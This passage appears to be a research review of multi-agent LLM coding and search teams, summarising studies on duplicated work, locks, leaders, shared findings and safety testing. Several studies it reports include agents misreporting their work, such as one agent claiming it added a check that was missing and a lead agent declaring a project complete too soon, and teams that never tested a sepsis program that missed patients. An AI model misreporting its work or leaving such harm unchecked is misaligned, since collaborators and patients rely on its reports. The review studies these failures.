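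In one of the broken promises, an agent told its partner that it would add a required check at the start of a function, at lines 100 to 104, and later reported that it had done so. The partner relied on this, but the check was missing after the merge. The two agents worked on separate copies, so the partner could not see whether the check had been added.

In another run, an agent did not act on accurate information from its partner. The partner said exactly where it would insert a set of global filters. The agent had said it would use them, but it wrote its code as if they would not be there.

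Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is partly to blame, because it teaches models to be cautious about claims they cannot verify. That caution makes sense with users who might mislead them, but an agent in an isolated workspace has to rely on its partner's word. The hypothesis does not fit the run with the missing check well, because the partner in that run believed too much. More trust might have saved the run with the filters, but a way to verify claims would have helped in both. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the first line of a new function into the message, agree on an exact insertion point and test the combined code before they report success.

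The benchmark makes such verification unusually difficult because agents first see each other's work after both have finished. The 25% success rate applies to agents under that condition and should not be generalized to all coding teams, since agents that push their work to a shared repository every few minutes can read and run each other's code.

In the successful runs, the agents sometimes coordinated well without being prompted to. Both agents explicitly confirmed who would do what, or they divided a file by line numbers. Sometimes one agent offered two complete plans for both agents' work, so that the other only had to choose. These exchanges were rare. The researchers also tried to improve the prompt, but this helped only marginally, and they concluded that the wording was not the main problem.

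Rules in the surrounding software may work better than further instructions. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) ran four simulations in which agents acting for different users shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Blocking agents from placing an order until they had read their messages fixed more of the failed group orders than rerunning them unchanged. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. Agents with different users have a harder job than two copies working on a common task, but in both cases a message doesn't help if the recipient acts before considering it.

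### A job that would not divide

Carlini's compiler is a much larger project than any of the benchmark tasks. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates the project to 5 February 2026. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the 16 agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust for just under $20,000. The compiler can compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three kinds of processor. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. According to Willison, Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

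The agents had no leader and sent each other no messages. Each session started with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on the state of the project and update them often. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. Resolving them was easier than in CooperBench because an agent that found a conflict could see both versions and run the tests.

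The agents also used the tests to divide the work. While hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could pick a different one. Once almost all of them passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. They had to compile the whole kernel before they could see whether it ran, so they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have. Locks could not solve this, because a lock on the one available task would have left the other 15 agents with nothing to do.

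Carlini used GCC, an established compiler known to work, to create separate tasks. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel ran, the bug was not in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again, until only a few possible sources of the failure were left. Since different agents worked with different files, they now found different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, and finding these pairs took a further search.

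The agents could divide the work once they had separate failures to choose from, but a person had to notice that they were stuck and design a test that separated the failures. This outside coordination was considerable, and it depended on a correct compiler to compare with, which most projects lack. Carlini also spent most of his effort on tests and feedback. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so an automatic check had to approve each change before it entered the shared code. Carlini also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, because the others frequently wrote functions that already existed.

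The project shows that a team of this kind can complete a large program, but not how much sooner than one agent could, because Carlini did not run one agent alone on the same job. Carlini reports that the model mattered a great deal. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could produce a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

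### Larger teams and newer models

Anthropic later gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game together. Its report, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), mainly measures how many of the agents' pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, were merged and how much the agents worked on the same files.

With 80 agents, the teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its pull requests while also working a lot on shared files. Sonnet 4.6 is also the Claude model that Mieczkowski and colleagues used, so newer models might lose less time when they choose their own tasks.

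Identical agents still tend to make identical choices, even with newer models. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) named "mvp-game-loop". This resembles the earlier case of the three Gemini agents that claimed the same first task. Locks can resolve such collisions afterwards, but it would be simpler to reduce them by giving each agent a different starting point.

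Although changes flowed smoothly, all the games were bad. They were too fast for people to play and hard to understand, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste in game design. Results differed little whether the prompt let the agents form their own teams, told them which kinds of team to form or made one of them chief executive. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) found that the same ten agents scored up to 13 points higher on a different test, ProgramLab, when they had a better team structure. How much a structure helps therefore probably depends on whether it suits the job.

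## Sharing findings during long open-ended searches

A team cannot divide a task into parts if nobody knows what the parts are. An agent working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, or inventing a better algorithm, may need an idea that nobody could have planned for. A second agent can still help by finding that idea first and sharing it.

Park and colleagues gave tasks of this kind to teams of identical agents with no leader or assigned roles. Each agent has its own context and drafts folder, and the agents communicate through a shared directory. The directory contains a log of findings, a record of evidence against ideas, a list of scores and an empty file where the agents can write rules for themselves.

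At the start, each agent claims a number by creating a numbered folder. The operating system lets only one agent create a given folder, so no two agents get the same number. Each agent then writes down its planned approach, reads the others' plans and chooses a different approach if an agent with a lower number already plans the same thing. The three Gemini agents that claimed the same programming task had no such tie-breaker.

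The prompt discourages copying. An agent should adopt a teammate's approach only if a measured and reproduced result clearly beats its own, if its own approach is blocked, or if time is running out. Even then, it should keep one real difference from the teammate's approach. After three attempts without a better score, it should switch to a different kind of approach, preferably one that no teammate is using.

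### Games without instructions

A game in ARC-AGI-3 has six to ten levels, and on each level an agent may take up to five times as many actions as the human baseline. Each agent on a team plays its own copy of the game, so it benefits from a teammate's solution only by repeating the moves. The team succeeds if any member clears all the levels. Park and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 games. They wanted a model with room to improve, and they note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now do well on the benchmark.

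Teams of three solved a game in 4.6% of trials, and the best of three separate agents did so in 1.4%. It would take 13 separate agents to match a team of three and 33 to match a team of five. These equivalents come from a calculation based on 64 separate runs of each game. If s of n runs succeeded, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them is a success is

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

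where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. On the game FT09, six of the 64 runs succeeded, which gives 26% for three separate agents and 40% for five. Teams of three solved it in 90% of trials and teams of five in all of them.

Only four of the 25 games were solved. The published rates imply that lone agents solved two of them, AR25 and SB26, once each in 64 runs, and the figure of 33 separate agents depends heavily on those two successes. If lone agents had solved each of those games twice, about 21 of them would have matched the team of five. The result on LP85 is more robust. No lone agent solved that game, but teams of five did so in 65% of trials. Even if a lone agent's true success rate were 5%, at least one of five separate agents would succeed only 23% of the time.

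Sharing also helped the average team member. The benchmark's official score rewards using fewer actions, so an agent that needs twice as many as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level. Lone agents scored 3.8% on average, while the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%, about as much as the best of five separate agents.

The teams' larger token use does not explain their lead. According to Park and colleagues, matching a team of five with separate agents would take 4.9 times as many output tokens as the team used. On SB26, a lone agent allowed five times the usual number of actions never finished the game, while teams of five allowed the same total number of actions finished it in 15% of trials.

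The teams needed a large budget, however. With up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, agents working separately solved more than teams did. When five agents had to share the number of actions normally given to one, they did worse than a single agent, and on LP85 none of them got past the first level. An agent that has hardly explored has little to report, and its teammates still have to read what it sends.

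### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

In two longer tasks, the agents could check their numerical score as often as they liked. In the first, they wrote a program that packs shapes made of up to ten squares into the smallest possible rectangle. The score is the share of the rectangle that the shapes fill, averaged over 70 hidden cases. In the second, they had to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten MNIST digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. The table gives the best result from each set of runs.

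| Task | Model | Time limit | Separate agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 hours | 0.883 (60 runs) | 0.945 (20 teams of three) |
| Packing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.891 (12 runs) | 0.910 (2 teams of four) |
| Packing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 hours | 0.893 (12 runs) | 0.922 (2 teams of four) |
| Digit recognition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 hours | 3,160 bytes (4 runs) | 1,957 bytes (1 team of four) |

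The previous best packing score was 0.894, and the smallest human-designed classifier took 2,461 bytes. Park and colleagues made that classifier themselves by compressing an open-source model, so a person trying to win this contest might have made a smaller one.

The teams won every comparison, but how well the best run in a set does depends partly on luck. Sonnet teams scored higher in three hours than in 72, which Park and colleagues attribute to the small number of long runs. The classifier result comes from a single team. The records of who contributed what are therefore useful, because they show whether the agents used each other's discoveries.

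In the winning three-hour run, one agent noticed that placing every piece as low as possible left holes that later pieces could not fill. It proposed choosing the position where a piece touches the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and hardly raised the score. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece within the two-second limit per case. This raised the score above 0.90. A third agent also counted contact with the walls of the box, and further refinements brought the score to 0.945.

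The agents in the classifier team began with four different designs. One agent found a small network that applies the same filters nine times in a row, and within ten minutes the other three had adopted it. They then improved different parts of it. Much later, the agent that had found the network had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was 1,970 bytes. It combined its version with a teammate's more compact scoring layer to reach 1,959 bytes, and the teammate's reordering of the stored numbers saved the last two bytes.

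Coordination again slowed the teams at first. The classifier team trailed the separate agents for about an hour, and in the 72-hour packing runs the teams took a lasting lead only after two to four hours.

### Why a running score matters

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model. Suppose that a task needs several improvements in order, and that agent i would take time X_ij to find improvement j. Separate agents finish when the fastest of them has found every improvement alone. A team can move on whenever any member finds the next one:

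T_separate = min_i Σ_j X_ij and T_team = Σ_j min_i X_ij.

Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first improvement and five for the second, while agent B needs four and two. Each would take six hours alone, but they take three if they share findings, because A finds the first improvement after one hour and B finds the second two hours later. If the task needs only one improvement, it takes the same time with or without communication.

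The model assumes that agents can pass on an improvement without overhead and recognise it as one. The second assumption often fails on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for agents that work through a command line. The official test runs only after the agents have stopped, and the checks available before then can be incomplete. In a task about a mailing list, for instance, the public check covers subscribing, but the official test also covers sending announcements and unsubscribing.

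Two communicating Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 60.7% of these tasks, compared with 62.4% for two separate agents and 52.5% for one. The difference between the pairs is less than two tasks, too small to show that communication hurt performance. The separate pair also had an advantage because it succeeded if either of its two results passed, while the communicating pair had to submit a single result.

### Looking for software flaws

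Anthropic compared the two approaches on a task where discoveries depend less on each other. Its team of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents had identical prompts, shared a forum, and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent then decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the other approach, independent agents each searched an assigned section of code.

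The team found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, or about ten per million, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had been told to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories, though the rounded figures would still put the team somewhat ahead, at about five flaws per million tokens.

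The team's apparent advantage therefore came largely from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done as well, although they might also have searched the same places as each other. The forum may have helped in other ways, since the agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so it would help to use both methods when the goal is to find as many flaws as possible.

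### How a team settles on one idea

A shared finding can save each agent a search, but it can also end searches that would have found something better. Once an early success is in the log, every agent has it in its context. Because the agents run on the same model, they tend to judge it and build on it in similar ways. Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents also tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong.

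Park and colleagues include this herding in their model. If each agent finds improvements at an average rate λ, a team of k agents that search in different ways takes an average time of m/(kλ) to find m improvements. If the agents form only g groups, each searching in one way, the time rises to m/(gλ). Five agents that follow two lines of reasoning therefore take as long as two agents that search differently, but cost as much to run as five.

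Agents can also converge on similar projects without seeing any results. Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents that cannot see each other's work can still duplicate it. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs experiments to improve the training of a small language model. In a reduced version with six isolated agents, five found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. Duplicate experiments used about a third of the budget. After that, the agents that made progress followed separate paths but could not combine their results, and the best of them did worse than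 the full team. The full team also had other kinds of agents, so the lack of communication may not explain the whole difference.

A lone agent can get stuck in its own earlier reasoning. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of an agent on the same programming problem. The copies' best scores levelled off at values between 68 and 100, and large additional budgets did not close the gaps. The researchers mapped the solutions by having a language model judge which ones took similar approaches. Most runs stayed in one small region of the map, which they call an idea basin.

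Groups can also fail in the opposite way, when a decisive finding does not change their decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only single agents held favoured the right one. An agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. To fix this, the group has to give more weight to what one member reports, which a better filter against bad ideas would not achieve.

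### Exploring before checking

Lattimer and colleagues designed a mathematical prover to address the problem of early agreement, drawing on research about human organisations. They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions. Independent agents solved 35% (about 8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and the phased organisation solved 78% (about 18). With so few problems, the team's lead of five over the independent agents could be partly due to chance, but the phased organisation's lead of ten over them is hard to explain that way.

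The prover first explores alternative lines of reasoning, and a team then checks each promising answer. This division makes sense because agents looking for a proof should try different routes, whereas agents checking a finished proof should reach the same verdict. The checkers also provide a signal about whether the work so far is sound, which is otherwise unavailable until the proof is complete. In the earlier experiment with 64 small Qwen3 workers, accuracy likewise improved when the workers explored alone before sharing findings.

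The scores do not separate the effect of exploring more widely from that of checking more carefully. Cai and colleagues did separate two parts of a related method, fork-and-flush. It starts four agents from scratch, and only the one with the best score continues. After one third and again after two thirds of the budget, four new agents receive a copy of that agent's files but not its conversation. Each works for about 6% of the budget, and again only the best continues.

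Fork-and-flush averaged 0.78 on 13 long tasks, with scores rescaled to run from 0 (poor) to 1 (best). At equal cost, a single long run averaged 0.47 and the best of four separate runs averaged 0.54. On the 11 tasks used to test the method's parts, a single run scored 0.45. Clearing the conversation alone raised this to 0.55, branching alone to 0.57, and both together to 0.71. The gain from clearing the conversation suggests that old reasoning can hold an agent back even when the files it produced are worth keeping.

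Fork-and-flush uses the same mechanism as the model of shared progress, since every branch starts from the best result so far. But the agents exchange no messages, and the software selects what to pass on. This works only where a program can score the results. It may also be a cheaper way to get some of what Park and colleagues got from communication. On the packing task, the best fork-and-flush run with GPT-5.6 Terra scored 95.3 out of 100. The best single run scored 94.3, so the newer model working alone nearly matched the Sonnet 4.6 team's record of 0.945, though the budgets differed.

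### Which searches gain from sharing

How useful one agent's result is to another depends on the structure of the search. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of search in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*. When agents guess a password, a wrong guess gives no information about the remaining ones, so messages can only prevent repetition. When each step reveals the next and always takes one round of work, extra agents do not help. When agents trace a fault from a large component down to a small one, ruling out a component helps only the agents searching inside it. Messages are most valuable when many candidate answers share an assumption, because one test can then eliminate all of them.

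For the last two kinds, Zheng and colleagues calculate how many teammates an agent needs to hear from. In a simplified case, each wrong hypothesis that survives a round splits into b more detailed ones, and a message from one teammate eliminates it with probability q. With d teammates, the number of wrong hypotheses is multiplied in each round by about

b(1 − q)^d.

If b is 2 and q is 0.1, the factor is 1.06 with six teammates and 0.96 with seven, so it takes seven messages per round to stop the wrong hypotheses from multiplying. Rule-based agents behaved much as the theory predicts. Language models, including GPT-6 Luna, fitted it less well because they sometimes followed each other or did not message their teammates.

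Extra agents help in the games and the packing task, unlike in a sequence of fixed steps, because the time to the next discovery varies from agent to agent. Whichever agent gets there first can share the result, and the whole team can build on it. Searching for software flaws is more like searching for the passwords. One flaw rarely leads to the next, although agents can reuse a tool or technique for finding flaws, and this fits the similar yield per token in the core directories. A proof needs successive discoveries but has no running score, so the phased prover relies on a team of checkers, whereas the packing agents could submit their program.

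The studies are harder to compare on compute. Park and colleagues compared teams with separate agents across a range of budgets and found the budget at which the teams overtook the separate agents. Anthropic gave its team four times as many tokens as its independent agents, but the team found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so the comparison per token is still informative. Lattimer and colleagues' prover explores several routes and has a team check each promising answer, so it presumably makes more model calls than a single agent, which may explain some of the rise from 35% to 78%.

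## Duplicated work, needless checking and stalling

Two workers that can read each other's text may still both solve the same equation. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models often become too "focused" on what they are writing to notice that a partner has already solved the problem or spotted a mistake. The prompt includes an instruction to avoid redundant work, but on a long problem that instruction is soon thousands of tokens back in the context.

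### Asking about redundant work

To counter this, Hogwild! picks a worker at random about every 1,000 tokens and begins its next paragraph with "Quick check: am I doing redundant work? (yes/no):". The model has to continue from there, so it will most likely write an answer next. Rodionov and colleagues adapted the idea from s1, a 2025 method that adds words such as "Wait" to a model's reasoning to prolong it.

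The question sometimes makes a worker change approach. In one transcript, Bob answered yes because Alice was already computing the third term of a sequence, and instead looked for a pattern that would simplify the whole recurrence. In a problem about frogs, Bob reported considering much the same things as Alice, then turned to the distances between the frogs. Other workers rightly carried on. Alice observed that Bob was analysing the same inequality but in a different case, and continued with an area calculation for x > 5/8. Two workers didn't answer yes or no. One wrote "Let me continue" and the other set up an equation.

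Even a clear answer does not reliably predict what the worker does next. In a problem about a long product, Alice answered "no", remarked that Bob was working on the same product, and then tried another approach. Measuring how often the question works would require comparing the steps before and after it in many runs.

QwQ-32B's accuracy on LIMO fell when Rodionov and colleagues left the question out, but they published the result only as a curve, so the size of the drop is hard to state. The cause is also uncertain, because the question makes a worker reconsider its current step, which could help even when no work is being duplicated. A neutral interruption, such as "is this step correct?", would have been a useful control. The researchers suspect that training models to collaborate could make the question unnecessary.

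The random choice of worker also limits the remedy. If Alice has finished a calculation that Bob is still doing, only Bob can drop it. With two workers, there is a one in four chance that neither of the next two questions goes to Bob.

Agents with separate memories can avoid some duplicated work by announcing what they are about to do. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), agents shared a forum while they searched for better solutions. On one task, after a single agent started announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates began to do the same. An announcement comes before any duplicated work starts, whereas the inserted question usually comes after.

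### The steps after 869

Workers can also spend too long confirming an answer they already have. In the transcript on the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1, Bob multiplied the numbers while Alice looked for a general formula. Bob had the answer in the sixth of the transcript's 11 steps.

| Step | What the worker does |
|---|---|
| Bob 3 | Works out that 869² = 870² − 2 × 870 + 1 = 755,161 and gives 869 as the answer |
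| Alice 4 | Finds the general formula and gets 869 from it |
| Bob 4 | Restates the result, then repeats Alice's calculation, 31 × 28 + 1 |
| Bob 5 | Notes that both methods agree |
| Bob 6 | Answers the question about redundant work with "no" |
| Alice 5 | Agrees with Bob and restates the formula |

Alice's fourth step does check Bob's multiplication, because the formula does not depend on it. Alice had probably begun the step before Bob finished, so stopping at once would have saved only part of the work. But there was little left to check, because squares near 755,161 are about 1,740 apart and a multiplication error would probably have produced a number that is not a square.

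Bob's fourth step could hardly have found an error, since it put the same number into the same formula. When asked about redundant work, Bob answered "no" and gave as the reason that Alice was also confirming the pattern, even though this overlap made the work redundant. Bob added that they could conclude, but neither worker then wrote the final answer in the required form, and the software had to force it.

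A simple estimate shows when a second derivation is worth its tokens. Let e be the chance that the first answer is wrong, d the chance that the check detects an existing error, and r the chance that the workers then correct it. If the check never makes a right answer wrong, it raises the chance of a correct final answer by

e × d × r.

With e = 0.2, d = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the gain is eight percentage points. If the first answer has a 99% chance of being correct, the same check adds only 0.4 points. The workers should compare this gain with that from using the same tokens on something else, such as a part of the problem that no worker has started.

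The value of d depends mostly on whether the check uses a different method from the original work. In the counting problem, a team that counted the multiples of 15 twice would get 533, and dividing 1,000 by 3 and by 5 again would give the same total. The team could find the mistake by listing the multiples of 3 or 5 up to 30. The list has 14 numbers, but adding the ten multiples of 3 to the six multiples of 5 gives 16. Making this list also takes less work than repeating the calculation. Using a different method probably matters even more when the workers are copies of one model.

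### Tests that nobody runs

Agents in larger teams sometimes check too little rather than too much. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight modules. The coders could not message each other, but everyone could read the shared files and run the code.

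One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of those and nobody else would cost

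(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The two goals conflict, so the agents had to choose between them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. Teams scored 59 percentage points below the single agent with Mythos Preview, and about 35 points below it with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, the gap was at most about five points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. The complete program can miss patients even when all eight modules pass their own tests. The coders concentrated on their own modules, so teams were less likely than a lone agent to run the complete program on real data and see that it missed patients. When an agent on a team did notice, it was also less likely to fix the fault.

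To test this explanation, the researchers had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent in a run had tested the whole program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. On average, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. After a statistical adjustment for the three behaviours, the difference was 0.039. The behaviours therefore account for

(0.241 − 0.039) ÷ 0.241 = 84%

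of the gap. This is good evidence but not proof of the cause, because nobody assigned the behaviours at random. They also explained much less in a second job, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. There they accounted for 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, so neither job's result would have predicted the other's.

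More review did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, and in some versions they told the reviewers to test the safety of the whole system. A group chat partly helped two of the models on the sepsis job. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager set out the safety requirements in a document. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their choices more cautious.

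A safety lead, unlike a manager who controls everything, lets the other agents exchange findings. The failing teams already had a manager, who handed out the modules but made no one responsible for testing the result. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, one of ten Qwen3.8-27B agents assigned the work and collected the reports, and the others never saw each other's findings. On three search tasks, these teams did worse at every budget than both independent agents and teams without a manager. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average team without a manager scored 76.5.

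### Agents that stop acting

Paliskara and colleagues observed agents that did nothing. In one of their simulations, four to 16 researchers share a budget of tokens for computing jobs that run overnight. Each agent serves a different researcher and can message the other agents and change or cancel jobs.

Doing nothing wastes tokens in this simulation because the jobs start by themselves. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. At the planned speed, the jobs need 15 hours, but the tokens run out after a little over five. If no agent intervenes, most jobs are then only about a third done, and unfinished work earns nothing.

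As the teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Sonnet 5, the average number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6. Large teams also stopped early. In 96% of the runs with 16 GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent tried to do anything in the final third of the run. Lower participation went with lower scores. Team size may not explain the whole decline in participation, because larger teams had different sets of jobs.

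Working for different users probably matters too, since an agent may be reluctant to cancel another user's job. Claude Opus 5 never cancelled or cut one without agreement. Copies that work for the same user have less reason to hesitate. In the preassigned programming teams, some agents had idle rounds simply because they had finished all their tasks.

Adding a leader without any jobs of its own improved results at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible score. It helped both when only the leader could change jobs and when the leader only gave advice. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the leader got better results with teams of four and eight than a single agent that served all the users. But this comparison favours the leader, because it was told to spend the tokens where they would do the most good, while the single agent was told only to do its best for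 everyone.

A team may not need a leader if it has a clear order of priorities. In a second simulation, four agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, without enough time for every change. The ordinary Opus 5 team delivered 81% of the best possible value. It delivered 97% when it had a leader, a stated order of priorities and an early decision to drop the last change. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without the leader.

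Agents in a simulated clinic had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients in a full calendar, and they often had the information they needed but did not act on it. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, Opus 5 missed some cases, and in 80% of those at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents to insist on a same-day appointment, use information from other callers and make the booking before ending the call. Success across all the scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5.

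Group orders failed because agents often placed them before reading a teammate's request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders, 45.5% succeeded without any change, 47.4% when only a leader could place the order, and 73.1% when the agent had to read its messages first. A leader seems to help when nobody decides, but not when the deciding agent lacks information contained in its unread messages.

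### Locks held too long

Agents can also stall waiting for each other. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes such a problem at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The agents had equal roles and used a shared file to see what others were doing, claim a task and report progress. An agent had to lock the file before changing it.

Agents held the lock for too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

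If each agent needs the lock for a share h of its working time, a team can work at most 1/h times as fast as one agent. A team limited in this way to the speed of two or three agents would therefore have each agent holding the lock for between a third and a half of its time. If agents needed the lock only to add a line, say for 1% of their time, about 100 of them could share the same file. Carlini's compiler team avoided this bottleneck by giving every task its own lock, so an agent that kept its lock did not block the others.

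Lin adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that more prompting did not help and that agents rarely used a tool for waiting on another agent's work. A lock that expires unless its owner renews it, a common remedy in distributed systems, would have freed abandoned locks but not stopped agents from ignoring locks. Lin instead tried letting agents read the file freely and rejecting a change if the file had been modified since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still preferred small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the difficult parts.

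Lin then gave the agents separate roles. In an early version, one lead agent planned, launched workers, reviewed code and decided when the job was finished. It had too much to do, so it paused at random, stopped launching workers and declared the project complete too soon. In the final version, planners only divided the work and could pass part of it to other planners. Workers each completed one task in their own copy of the code and reported back to the planner. Hundreds of them could then work on a web browser for a week without human intervention.

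A planner can divide much of the work on a browser in advance because it follows published specifications, whereas a search depends on findings that nobody could have assigned. This difference may explain why the results of this design seem to conflict with the poor results of managed teams in searches. Lin's evidence is also less controlled, because the models and the design changed during the project and no team with equal roles did the same job for comparison.

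Requiring every change to be free of errors caused further stalls, because one small mistake could hold up the whole system. Many agents then left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way, much as Carlini's agents did with the Linux kernel. Lin got more work done by accepting a small, steady number of errors and fixing them before a release. An agent that approved and merged every change also became a bottleneck, so Lin removed it.

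### Replies to replies

Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* describes a loop in which agent A records a finding, agent B writes a follow-up, A responds to it, and so on. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but the agents keep using tokens without getting closer to an answer.

The software can encourage this. In the system that Srinivasan and colleagues built, an incoming message wakes an idle agent, so even a thank-you can restart an agent that had finished. A run ends when no messages or tasks are left or when it reaches a time or round limit.

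A small calculation shows why group chats are especially vulnerable. Suppose that each message leads to r replies on average. If r is below 1, one message starts an exchange of

1/(1 − r)

messages on average, including the first. Two agents that answer 80% of the time exchange five messages. In a group of five where everyone sees every message, each of the other four has to reply only 30% of the time for r to reach 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Above 1, the expected number of messages grows without limit until the tokens or the time run out.

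Anthropic recommends deciding in advance when to stop. The software can set a time limit or end the run after several cycles without a new finding, or one agent can decide when the answer is good enough. A limit of two steps without a new result would have ended work on the square-root problem at Bob's fifth step. The same limit could stop a team about to make progress, so a hard search should be allowed more steps without a new result than a finished calculation.

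A similar loop can arise between an agent that writes and one that checks. If the writer cannot fix what the checker objects to, they pass the work back and forth indefinitely. Anthropic suggests limiting the number of rounds and then asking a person or returning the best attempt with its known faults. A checker with only a vague criterion, such as whether the work is "good", tends to approve everything.

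### How common these failures are

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) provides a widely used count of these failures. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it covers 1,642 recorded runs of seven systems and sorts the failures into 14 types. These fall into three groups: system design faults, misalignment between agents, and poor verification.

Two of the types are close to the failures described here. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026) defines them as needlessly repeating completed steps and failing to recognise that the task is finished, which causes loops. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the same list of failures to agents that carry out investigations, reports them at 15.7% and 12.4%. These are probably shares of all failures counted, because with Gemini 3 Flash the paper found repeated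 steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Repetition is not a reliable sign of failure when it is at least as common in successful runs. An agent may have good reason to rerun a test after changing something.

There are two other reasons to be careful with such percentages. *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual types because the figures in the latest revision of the 2025 list differ from earlier ones. "Step repetition" is narrower than duplicated work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) treats it as a failure of agents in a shared process that does not arise when each agent has its own context. Agents with separate contexts can still run the same experiment, as the isolated agents in *AutoScientists* did, but a count of repeated steps could miss this duplication.

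In a passage quoted by *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues also argued that better models alone would not remove all these failures and that teams need good organisation. The results on the sepsis job fit this view, since some of the newest models had the largest gaps. But newer Claude models merged far more of their code in Anthropic's game project, so some coordination problems seem to shrink as models improve.

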